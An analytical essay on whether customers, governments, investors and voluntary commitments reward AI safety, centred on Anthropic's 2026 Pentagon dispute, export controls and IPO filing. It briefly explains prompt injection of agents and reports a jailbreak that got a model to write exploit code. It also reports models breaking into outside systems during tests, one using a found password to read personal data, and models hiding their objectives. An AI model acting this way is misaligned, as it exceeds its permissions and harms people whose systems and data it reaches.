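Customers have good reason to pay for protection against their own losses. If a data leak would cost a bank $2 million, a safeguard that reduces the yearly chance of a leak from 2% to 1% is worth $20,000 a year to the bank. A safeguard that reduces the yearly chance of a $100 billion catastrophe from 0.2% to 0.1% is worth $100 million a year to the world, but only $100 a year to a bank that would bear a millionth of the damage.

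Even $100 is probably more than the bank would pay. One customer's choice will hardly change how a developer handles its most dangerous models, and the bank is protected anyway if others pay. The bank does have some reason to ask about catastrophic risks, because it would suffer if an accident led regulators to shut down a model it depended on, but keeping a second vendor ready is an easier way to limit the loss.

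The bank may still prefer a developer with a reputation for safety. Its managers may assume that a company that worries about biological weapons will also protect customers' data. They may want a choice they can defend if something goes wrong, or they may simply like the company. A developer can therefore earn money from its general reputation even though nobody at the bank has checked the precautions behind it. The bank will probably find out and leave if the developer is careless with data, but it will renew the contract if the developer neglects its tests for biological weapons.

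Some safety work protects both the customer and the public. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email, and an AI agent that reads the text obeys them. A hijacked agent could send the customer's files to a thief or attack other companies. Customers are harmed directly by these attacks and can hire people to attempt them during a pilot, so a developer that only pretended to work on the problem would risk losing sales. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* lists research on resisting prompt injection among its security measures, and AIUC-1 covers it too. As companies give agents more access to their systems, they will probably become willing to pay for more of this work, including better monitoring of agents.

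Customers will pay only for the protection they need themselves. A bank whose agent can send emails but not run programs has little use for defences against an agent that writes malicious software. Progress against prompt injection is weak evidence that a developer would delay a dangerous model, although a salesperson may offer it as proof that the company takes safety seriously.

Other safeguards make the product worse for some of the people who pay for it. Filters against hacking also block security professionals looking for flaws to fix. Anthropic lets these professionals apply for access to some of the blocked uses. This is a sensible way to serve legitimate customers, but it also shows that commercial pressure favours looser filters, since customers notice when a filter wrongly refuses their requests but cannot see the attacks on other people that it prevents.

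## Governments as customers

A government ought to be the one large customer willing to pay for precautions against catastrophe that other buyers ignore, because it is responsible for the people a catastrophe would hurt. A safeguard worth $100 a year to a bank may be worth millions to a government. For example, if a country would bear a quarter of the damage from a $100 billion disaster, reducing the yearly chance of that disaster from 0.2% to 0.1% is worth $25 million a year to it.

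Governments also have powers that banks lack. A government can write terms for all its agencies and tell vendors to accept them, whereas a bank has to negotiate its contract. A government can also ask to test a model before release. Because it regulates the companies it buys from, a vendor that displeases it may lose much more than one account. The American government can exclude a vendor from other contracts, restrict its exports or invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

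In the earlier formula, a government can raise both p, the chance of catching a pretender, and F, the penalty. Whether this makes developers safer depends on what the government asks them for.

### What the rules ask for

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, sets the rules for most American agencies. In April 2025 it issued two memoranda that replaced those of the previous administration, according to a Department of Energy (2026) letter on procurement. The first, M-25-21, covers how agencies use AI. An agency must test an AI system and assess its likely effects before letting it influence decisions about people's rights or safety, and must keep monitoring it afterwards. The second, M-25-22, covers how agencies buy AI. They must stop vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without permission, and avoid becoming dependent on a single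 supplier. Both memoranda exempt national security systems, so they would not have settled the Pentagon's later dispute with Anthropic.

In December 2025 OMB's director, Vought, issued memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which added a demand for political neutrality. It carries out an executive order against "woke AI" and applies to large language models. The models must be truth-seeking, which includes admitting uncertainty when the evidence is incomplete or contradictory, and they must not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas" (quoted in GovExec, 2025). Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures, and Vought also told them to modify existing contracts. The law firm Crowell & Moring warned in *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) that a vendor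 that breaks the new clauses risks losing its contract.

An agency can check neutrality to some extent, for example by asking a model the same question about politicians from each party. But people disagree about which answers are neutral, and the agency decides. According to Federal News Network (2025), OMB said agencies should request enough documentation to assess how a vendor manages risk, but should not require sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A vendor therefore shows its compliance mostly through documents it wrote.

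European public buyers, by contrast, can attach model contract clauses supported by the European Commission when they buy AI. The clauses follow the EU's AI Act, and the stricter version requires the supplier to manage risks, document the system, allow human oversight and accept audits. They are voluntary and mainly protect the people a system helps to make decisions about. They contain nothing like the American test of ideology. The AI Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes, so a European defence ministry would also have to negotiate its own limits.

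| What the government asks for | Example | What satisfies it |
|---|---|---|
| Security of data and supply | M-25-22 | Contract terms on data and on changing supplier |
| Political neutrality | M-26-04 | Documents, and answers the agency considers neutral |
| Protection for people affected by decisions | M-25-21, the European clauses | Tests, impact assessments, human oversight |
| Freedom from the vendor's restrictions | The Pentagon's "any lawful use" term | The vendor's signature |
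| Resistance to misuse | The export controls of June 2026 | Safeguards that government testers cannot easily defeat |

A developer can satisfy one of these demands and fail another. The last two can conflict directly, because developers make a model harder to misuse partly by restricting what its users can do.

### Anthropic's two limits

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude in 2024, according to the court order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025 (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous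 warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), citing a later court opinion, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department in January 2026 to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, and that on 24 February he met Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept. According to Scientific American, an official had already told Axios that the administration would make the company "pay a price".

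Anthropic refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave a different reason for each limit. He did not object to fully autonomous weapons in principle and thought they might prove critical to national defence, but he considered current AI too unreliable to run them. He had offered to work with the department on making it more reliable. His objection to mass surveillance did not depend on the technology's reliability. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life, so a promise to obey the law would not have ruled out such surveillance.

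DW quotes the department's spokesman as calling mass surveillance of Americans illegal and denying any interest in weapons that operate without human involvement. If the department wanted neither, accepting the limits would not have restricted anything it planned to do, and dropping them would not have led to the uses Anthropic feared. The two sides were arguing about who should decide, and they also disagreed about wording. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that a late compromise offer came with "legalese" that would let the department ignore the safeguards whenever it liked.

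Amodei's statement also said the department had threatened to remove Claude from its systems, label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act to force the company to drop its limits. He pointed out that the last two threats were contradictory, since together they implied that Claude was both dangerous and essential.

On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could no longer do any business with the company. The formal notice that arrived on 4 March was narrower. Amodei (2026) said in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. He offered to keep supplying the military at nominal cost during a transition. Two days after the notice, the department ordered its own offices to remove Anthropic's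 products within 180 days.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon for classified networks on the day of Trump's order. It published part of the contract the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The company said it had the same two limits as Anthropic, plus a third on high-stakes automated decisions, and that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one. It also told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply-chain risk.

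OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon allows "all lawful purposes", a term Anthropic had refused. It bars OpenAI's system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so the Pentagon could not remove this restriction by changing them. The published text supports this for one directive, which it cites by date, but its general reference to department policy has no date.

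The original surveillance clause was similarly loose, because it prohibited only "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information. On 2 March OpenAI and the department added a ban on deliberate domestic surveillance, including surveillance with personal data bought from companies, the practice Amodei had described. The words "deliberate" and "intentionally" leave some room for dispute, but the amended clause is much closer to Anthropic's position.

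OpenAI relies on technical controls as well as the contract. Its models run only in the cloud, it operates its own filters, and its engineers with security clearances monitor how the department uses the models. OpenAI argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the weapon itself, although a weapon with a data link could in principle take instructions from the cloud. These controls may well work better than a strict ban that nobody monitors, but outsiders cannot tell because the work is classified.

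### The litigation

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled provisionally for the company on 26 March and struck down one designation on 27 August. Her assessment of the government's evidence in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) begins, "The record is slim." She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views, and she also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She observed that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which gave little sign that it feared sabotage (Weinger, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*).

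The other case, under a 2018 supply-chain security law, went to the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court refused to suspend that designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military procurement during an armed conflict, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. On 25 September it upheld the designation two to one. The majority accepted Hegseth's concern that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported.

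Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. Until the court acts, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it, but Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other business with those contractors.

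The government has a reasonable case for refusing to buy. Elected officials and the commanders under them, rather than software companies, answer for military decisions. Unlike a missile manufacturer, an AI developer may be able to change its product or cut off access after selling it. A commander has good reason to worry about that during an operation, even if the supplier is honourable. Amodei and Lin accepted that the department may choose its vendors.

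Punishing a vendor for its terms is harder to defend. If the department was concerned that Claude might refuse an order, it could have removed that risk by cancelling the contract, without telling contractors to stop using Claude in unrelated work. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the appeals court for basing key parts of its ruling on a dictionary when the congressional record pointed to a different kind of threat. The technology trade group CCIA also objected, in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), that contractors could no longer be sure what counts as a supply-chain risk. Its members also sell to the government, so they have an interest in a narrower law.

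### What the refusal cost

Anthropic says that the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. That figure may be too high, since a large loss helps its case in court, but its prospectus also warned investors that the dispute could drive customers away. The refusal therefore counts as a costly signal. Anthropic publicly listed the threats when it refused, and a company that cared only about revenue would probably have accepted the Pentagon's wording, or something close to OpenAI's.

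It is less clear how much Anthropic expected to lose. No American company had ever received the label, and Anthropic may have thought the threat was a bluff or that a court would block it. Losing the $200 million contract alone would have been a small loss. For a company with a hypothetical $20 billion in other sales, a 1% increase from customers who admired the refusal would have made up for it. A company that did not care about surveillance might have refused for that reason. This reasoning fails if the company expects to lose billions, so the threat of designation made the signal stronger.

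The goodwill Anthropic earned is hard to measure, but OpenAI's behaviour is indirect evidence that some people cared. OpenAI published a long comparison with Anthropic within a day and tightened its surveillance clause within three days, which it had little reason to do if its staff and customers were indifferent. Industry associations also supported Anthropic in court through TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), though a trade association can defend a company's legal rights without admiring the limits the company sets.

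The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic meant these two limits. It is much less informative about the company's precautions against catastrophe, and Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause while refusing the Pentagon.

### The export controls of June 2026

In June a different part of the government decided that Anthropic's restrictions were too weak. On 9 June the company had released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards for a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Three days later, the government ordered it to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details of the concern. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut down both models for everyone.

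The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. The jailbreak led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that every model the company tried, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. If so, the order removed a model from the market over something an attacker could have got from other models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but most of the models it named were public, so others can test the claim.

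Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, and acknowledged that it would also block harmless coding requests more often. In this case the government pushed against the commercial pressure for looser filters. On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations, more than 100 according to Fortune (2026), use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

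*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government required Anthropic to look for and fix security risks, work with it on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity. The Commerce Department could reimpose the controls if the company fell short. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models, along with staff and computing power to help them. Testers who can examine an unreleased model are much harder to mislead than readers of a system card. The promise to work with the government on protocols is vaguer, and officials will have considerable freedom to decide whether Anthropic has kept it.

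The order may have been another punishment for the quarrel in February, as its timing suggests, but no public evidence settles the question. In the same month as the order, OpenAI also limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request, which suggests a wider worry about cyberattacks. Still, OpenAI received only a request, while Anthropic received an order with immediate effect. Sam Altman accepted the case for extensive testing but complained about "the government picking the customers", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*.

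Some European lawmakers called the shutdown a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to secure its own AI. A foreign ministry that depends on Claude has to trust the American government as well as Anthropic, and Anthropic's safety record gives it no reason to trust that government.

### A customer that changes its mind

Between February and June, the American government penalised Anthropic first for contract terms that restricted its models too much, and then for not making its models resistant enough to jailbreaks. The two complaints concerned different issues, so they do not strictly contradict each other, but a developer could not have avoided both by becoming generally more or less cautious.

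A buyer's attitude can also change without an election. The Pentagon signed its 2025 contract with Anthropic under the same president and defence secretary who blacklisted the company eight months later. Anthropic's contracts with the department had never allowed the two disputed uses. An administration more worried about surveillance might have counted those limits in the company's favour.

This uncertainty makes it risky to take a clear position. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a specific limit on military use is worth 100 to a developer under sympathetic officials and costs it 150 under hostile ones, while a vague commitment to responsible use is worth 60 under either. The specific limit is the better choice only if the chance of sympathetic officials is above 84%. Below that, a developer that cares only about government revenue will choose the vague commitment, which officials of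 either kind can interpret as agreeing with them. A developer that cares about the limit for its own sake may still adopt it.

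## Safety claims made to investors

In October 2026 Anthropic had to explain its dispute with the American government to prospective shareholders. Investors care about such a dispute because it affects profits, and they have reason to judge a developer's safety work by its effect on profits too.

### What safety is worth to a shareholder

A careful developer is less likely to lose money to a scandal, a lawsuit or a ban, and people who trust it are easier to hire and sell to. But safety measures can also delay products, rule some out and provoke officials. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company is worth $1 trillion, that a ban would halve its value, and that delaying a model would cost it $10 billion. The delay pays for itself if it reduces the chance of a ban by more than two percentage points.

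Shareholders can lose only what they put in. If an AI developer worth $1 trillion caused a disaster that did $5 trillion of damage, its shareholders would lose at most $1 trillion. A precaution that cuts the yearly chance of the disaster from 0.2% to 0.1% is worth $5 billion a year to the world but only $1 billion to them, so they would refuse to pay $3 billion a year for it. A pension fund with investments across the whole economy would lose far more than its stake in the developer, but it usually owns too little of any one company to direct it.

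Unlike recruits and customers, investors can profit when a company misleads others about its safety, because a reputation for safety attracts staff and contracts whether or not it is deserved. An investor who discovered that a safety team had no power might worry about accidents but would have little reason to tell anyone.

### From the pitch to the prospectus

A founder's claim to a venture capitalist that the company takes safety more seriously than its rivals is cheap talk. American law forbids lying to investors even in private, but an investor who sues for fraud generally has to prove that the company knew the statement was false, or was reckless about whether it was true, and that the investor relied on it. This is hard to prove when the statement is that the company takes safety seriously.

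A company that sells shares to the public faces a much stricter rule. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can recover losses if the registration statement, which contains the prospectus, misstated a material fact or omitted one needed to keep the statement from being misleading. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. Buyers do not have to show that the company knew of the error. Its directors and the banks that sell the shares are also liable unless they can show that they investigated properly.

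Anthropic (2026) announced on 18 November that its offering consisted of 980 million shares at $83 each. If a false statement in the prospectus later caused the price to fall by 10%, buyers could claim about $8 billion. That would make F large in the earlier formula, although p, the chance of detection, may still be small.

This liability encourages companies to warn about as many risks as they can. American courts generally hold that a forecast cannot mislead investors if specific warnings accompany it, so each additional risk a company lists gives it some protection. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, compared these lists in several technology companies' filings and found that Anthropic's ran to 69,800 words, the quantum computing company Quantinuum's to 50,400 and Meta's to 15,600. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida,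 told CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*) that sprawling lists are common. The length of Anthropic's list is therefore weak evidence that the company is being candid.

A warning protects a company less if it describes as a possibility something that has already happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Google's parent, Alphabet, on these grounds over a privacy flaw the company had found and not disclosed, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. Anthropic thus had a legal reason to report, as Mills recounts, that four of its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, change system settings and read an individual's personal information, details that a sales pitch would be unlikely to include.

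Candour about AI risks can also expose a company to legal risk. In a passage that Chakravorti quotes, Anthropic warned investors that its public statements about these risks "may be used against us in litigation". The State of AI, a commentary site, said that a frank filing would help plaintiffs' lawyers, while a reassuring one would contradict what Anthropic's head of alignment science had said in public.

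### What Anthropic told buyers

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), made public on 26 October, presents the company's legal structure as "consistent with our commitment to artificial intelligence ('AI') safety and responsibility". Most of the filing's other statements about safety concern risks to the business. Nolan reports that the company listed Amodei's reputation among those risks and warned that customers worried by the Pentagon dispute might ask for extra protection in their contracts.

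Anthropic also told investors that its views on safety could cost it money. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company said it might face investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment in government contracts. It said officials might also treat its staff's visa applications less favourably, which would hurt hiring. It still expected to keep supporting political groups and speaking out on AI policy, although promising to be quieter would have reassured investors more.

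Mowshowitz thought the filing played down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make sacrifices for safety. He also concluded that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators whether or not other companies did, but would slow down only if the whole industry did.

The text gives his first point mixed support. Anthropic admitted that people inside the company worry about existential risk, and that its models have become better at hiding their objectives, so it may become less able to measure how well they are aligned. It also warned that the insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. These are serious admissions, but investors deciding what to pay for a share would want to know how likely the existential risks are, and a warning that AI "could" pose them doesn't give the probability. The warning would be true whether the chance was one in a million or 10% to 25%, which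 Nolan gives as Amodei's own estimate.

Anthropic told investors that its assessments "may" lead it to delay a model, restrict access to it or withhold it, as Sharma (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*. This wording allows for such sacrifices but does not commit the company to making them. In a passage Mills quotes, Anthropic also acknowledged that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures, but it did not commit to stopping if that happened. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic's central business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to rivals if it fails at this.

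A month later Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "at many points" given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. The contrast with the filing supports Mowshowitz, though lawyers drafting a prospectus have reasons to avoid even true boasts that a court might examine.

Anthropic has since gone further than Mowshowitz expected from the filing, so his second conclusion is partly out of date. On 30 November it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks without waiting for its rivals, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. It was also moving more than 100 people from building models to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved. However, Amodei proposed a law that would make every developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to build the next one, and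 Anthropic will try only 14 days by itself, so most of the slowing he wants still depends on others.

Anthropic announced the delay eleven days after its shares began trading, when it already had the buyers' money. The delay was real, but it could not have deterred anyone from buying shares in the offering, so it is weak evidence of how much investor pressure Anthropic would resist when it needs to raise more money.

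### Public-benefit status and the Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". This status makes it harder for shareholders to challenge directors who give up profit for that purpose. But the law does not specify how much profit directors should give up, and courts defer to almost any informed decision made without a conflict of interest.

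A careless company can become a public benefit corporation as easily as a careful one, so the status does little to show which companies are careful. OpenAI's business is a public benefit corporation. Elon Musk's xAI began as a similar kind of company in Nevada and gave up that status in 2024 without announcing it.

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. In a listed Delaware company, shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less, a threshold many funds could meet. People harmed by an accident cannot sue under this law unless they own enough shares. The company must also report periodically on how it has served the public benefit, and Chakravorti notes that Anthropic's disclosures describe effort more than results.

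Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a more distinctive signal. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect a majority of the board. A developer that cared only about profit would hesitate to give outsiders that power. However, the founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, and by Mowshowitz's reading they can overrule the Trust if employees vote with them. He also thinks the Trust looks aimed at good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

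Outside shareholders can do little to enforce the Trust's terms. Sharma found that to sue, they must hold at least 10% of the voting power, excluding the trustees' and founders' special shares, for a year and keep it throughout the lawsuit. At the listing price, that stake would cost tens of billions of dollars.

The Trust also has a limited role in decisions to release models. Under Anthropic's safety framework, the chief executive and one other officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The Trust and the board must both approve if the company relies heavily on the argument that its model adds little to the danger other companies' models already pose. A veto is useful here because a developer under pressure from rivals will be tempted to make that argument. Its usefulness depends on whether the trustees would use it against the founders, which can't be judged from cases where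 the two agree.

OpenAI made a stronger promise on paper in October 2025, when it turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit foundation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California allowed the change on conditions that they can enforce without owning shares. The company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits, on questions of safety and security, and a committee of the nonprofit can stop a release. But most of the same people initially sat on both boards, so the foundation's directors were largely supervising themselves. OpenAI submitted its own draft registration statement confidentially in June 2026, so investors at large cannot yet compare its account of the risks with Anthropic's.

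### When regulators punish false claims

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces American securities law, has brought several cases against "AI-washing", meaning false claims about a company's use of AI. Five of the best known are these:

| Defendant | The claim | What the SEC found or alleged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, an investment adviser (2024) | Its AI used clients' own data to choose investments | It had not built this | $225,000 penalty |
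| Global Predictions, an investment adviser (2024) | It was the first regulated AI financial adviser | It could not support the claim | $175,000 penalty |
| The founder of Joonko, a recruiting start-up (2024) | The company had AI technology and many large customers | She lied about both while raising at least $21 million | Civil and criminal charges |
| Presto Automation, which sold ordering systems to restaurants (2025) | Its system removed the need for people to take orders | Most orders needed human help | Order to stop, no fine |
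| The founder of Nate, a shopping app (2025) | AI completed customers' purchases | Contract workers did it by hand, while he raised over $42 million | Civil and criminal charges |

All five concern what the AI could do or whether it existed, not how safe it was. An investigator can check such claims by looking at the software or counting the workers. Joonko and Nate were private companies, which shows that even a private pitch can have consequences for the company if it contains a specific lie that somebody can check.

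The closest AI lawsuits about safety involve cars. Tesla shareholders sued over claims about how well and how safely its driver-assistance software worked. A federal judge in California dismissed the suit in 2024, partly because some statements concerned future plans, but allowed the shareholders to amend their complaint.

Outside AI, the SEC has penalized companies several times for safety claims made to investors. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million, roughly a day's revenue, for reassuring investors about the 737 MAX after the first of two crashes that killed 346 people in total. In 2023 the Brazilian mining company Vale agreed to pay about $56 million over statements about the safety of its dams, one of which had collapsed and killed 270 people. Securities law can therefore be used against false safety claims, but both cases followed disasters that exposed the problem.

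A developer can reduce its legal exposure by being vague. Courts often dismiss lawsuits over general statements of good character, which they call puffery, because no reasonable investor would rely on them. A commitment to responsible AI probably counts as puffery. Anthropic took a larger risk when it told investors that a specialist team analyses each model before release for abilities that could help cyberattackers. If the company skipped the analysis for one model, a former employee could show that the statement was false. Because of that risk, the statement is better evidence of Anthropic's safety practices than the company's statement of purpose.

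### Whether investors pay for safety

Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026) reports that the shares sold above the proposed range, so 93 pages of risks did not put buyers off. Investors may have considered the warnings and decided the profits were worth the risk, or they may have treated the warnings as standard legal language.

Professional analysts consider how a developer is governed. Before the filing, PitchBook (2026), a financial data firm, scored several aspects of Anthropic's expected offering and gave governance 8.0. It expected that score to be between 5.5 and 8.5 after the filing, the widest range on its list, depending partly on whether the founders kept control and the Trust kept its status. But investors want to know who controls any company they invest in, and a clear answer can raise the price without making a model safer.

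Anthropic's delay of its next model on 30 November was a more direct test of how investors would react. Six days earlier, 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI and Anthropic staff fear top AI models are too dangerous* (2026) had warned that a model held back for safety earns nothing, and that investors had priced AI companies and their suppliers on the assumption that new models would arrive on schedule. Yet Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement, according to Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026).

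The 7% rise is too large for the six-week delay to explain. At the listing valuation, the rise is worth about $100 billion. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, so six weeks of revenue is less than $8 billion, and the existing models would keep selling during the delay. To justify the rise on safety grounds alone, investors would have had to believe that six weeks of extra work lowered the chance of losing the entire company by about seven percentage points.

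Other news could have moved the price. Nolan notes that rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had circulated over the weekend, and Amodei also used his essay to ask for laws that would slow the company's competitors. The shares had been trading for less than two weeks, and the prices of new shares often vary widely. At most, the episode suggests that investors did not regard a short delay as a disaster. This matters because executives sometimes blame investors for their own reluctance to wait.

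A proper test would compare many safety announcements with the share price changes that followed, after subtracting movements in the wider market. There is little data for this so far. The BBC, as cited by Inquisitr, described Anthropic as the first company devoted purely to AI to sell shares to the public. Alphabet, Google DeepMind's parent, earns most of its money from advertising, so the effect of news about DeepMind's safeguards would be hard to detect in its share price.

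Altman said in September that concerns about safety made it an "ill-advised moment" for OpenAI to go public, according to Estrada (2026) in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*. By December OpenAI had cut its private fundraising target from $30 billion to at most $20 billion, and its target valuation from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, because investors had shown less interest than it expected (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*). Altman may have meant what he said, since a listed company has to explain to shareholders every quarter why a delay for safety cost them money. But he would have had reason to say the same thing if he already expected weak demand for the shares.

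## Voluntary commitments as a way to hold off binding law

A legislature can make a safety precaution compulsory for every developer, which no investor or customer can do. Developers that want to avoid a law may therefore offer to take some of the same precautions voluntarily. The offer can forestall a law by weakening the demand for it. How much this protects the public depends largely on whether anyone can check what the developers do.

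### How much self-regulation is enough

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models how firms can use voluntary measures to head off environmental laws. In the model, firms first choose how much protection to provide. Consumers then decide whether to spend money and effort organising a campaign for a law. If they do, both sides try to influence how strict the law will be. Firms can avoid this fight by regulating themselves just enough that a campaign is no longer worth it to consumers.

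Suppose a law would give the public 10 units of protection, each worth 10, and a campaign for it would cost 60. If firms do nothing, the public gains 40 by campaigning, so it campaigns. If firms already provide four units voluntarily, the law would add only six, worth 60. That only equals the cost of the campaign, so the public has no reason to start one.

The public loses nothing in this example, because it gets 40 either way, as 100 minus the cost of a campaign or as four units without one. If each unit costs the firms 5, they pay 20 instead of 50. If they add a fifth unit to be safe, the public gains too, so a promise that prevents a law is not necessarily a trick. Maxwell and his co-authors worked out when self-regulation benefits everyone in this way, once the costs of political influence are included.

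But the four units have to be real. If the public cannot tell real units from claimed ones, the firms can claim four, provide none, and still stop the campaign. The firms then save another 20 and the public loses 40. Some scepticism won't help much, because firms can claim eight units if the public believes only half of what they claim.

The units also have to last. Firms could withdraw them after the campaign ends, and a second campaign may be harder to run than the first if supporters have lost interest.

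How much the firms must offer depends on the threat they face. If a scandal brings in volunteers and cuts the cost of a campaign from 60 to 30, firms must offer seven units instead of four. If a campaign would cost more than 100, they don't need to offer any. Firms will therefore probably promise more when a law looks likely.

Maxwell and his co-authors found some support for this in American data on toxic chemicals. They used membership in conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation, and found that releases fell faster between 1988 and 1992 in states with more members. Those states may have differed in other ways, such as what local customers wanted. The public could see the figures because federal law required factories to report their releases. In the same period, chemical companies adopted a code of conduct called Responsible Care after the disaster at Bhopal in India.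 The code had no explicit penalties for members that fell short, and King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, found that members did not improve faster than other companies.

### The White House commitments of 2023

Seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023, eight months after ChatGPT's release, while Congress was holding hearings on AI. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft, share information about risks and report publicly on what their models could do. The commitments were meant to stand in for law only until regulation covered the same issues.

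Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked all 16 companies. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording, and searched for evidence in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports. Two of them separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

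The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average hides large differences between promises:

| Part of the commitments | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what models can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
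| Report unsuitable uses | 15 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Test for every kind of risk the commitments name | 2 |
| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Every company described its models' capabilities, which it would have done anyway to sell them. Every company also got credit for taking part in a forum because they all belonged to the same government-run consortium. Only Google and Inflection satisfied the indicator on safety teams, so neither OpenAI nor Anthropic published enough to show that it had given a safety team adequate resources or authority.

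Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, which a thief could copy and run. The average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. They scored highest, at 92%, on marking AI-generated sound and images so that people can recognise them, but many got those points by default because they made no models that generate either.

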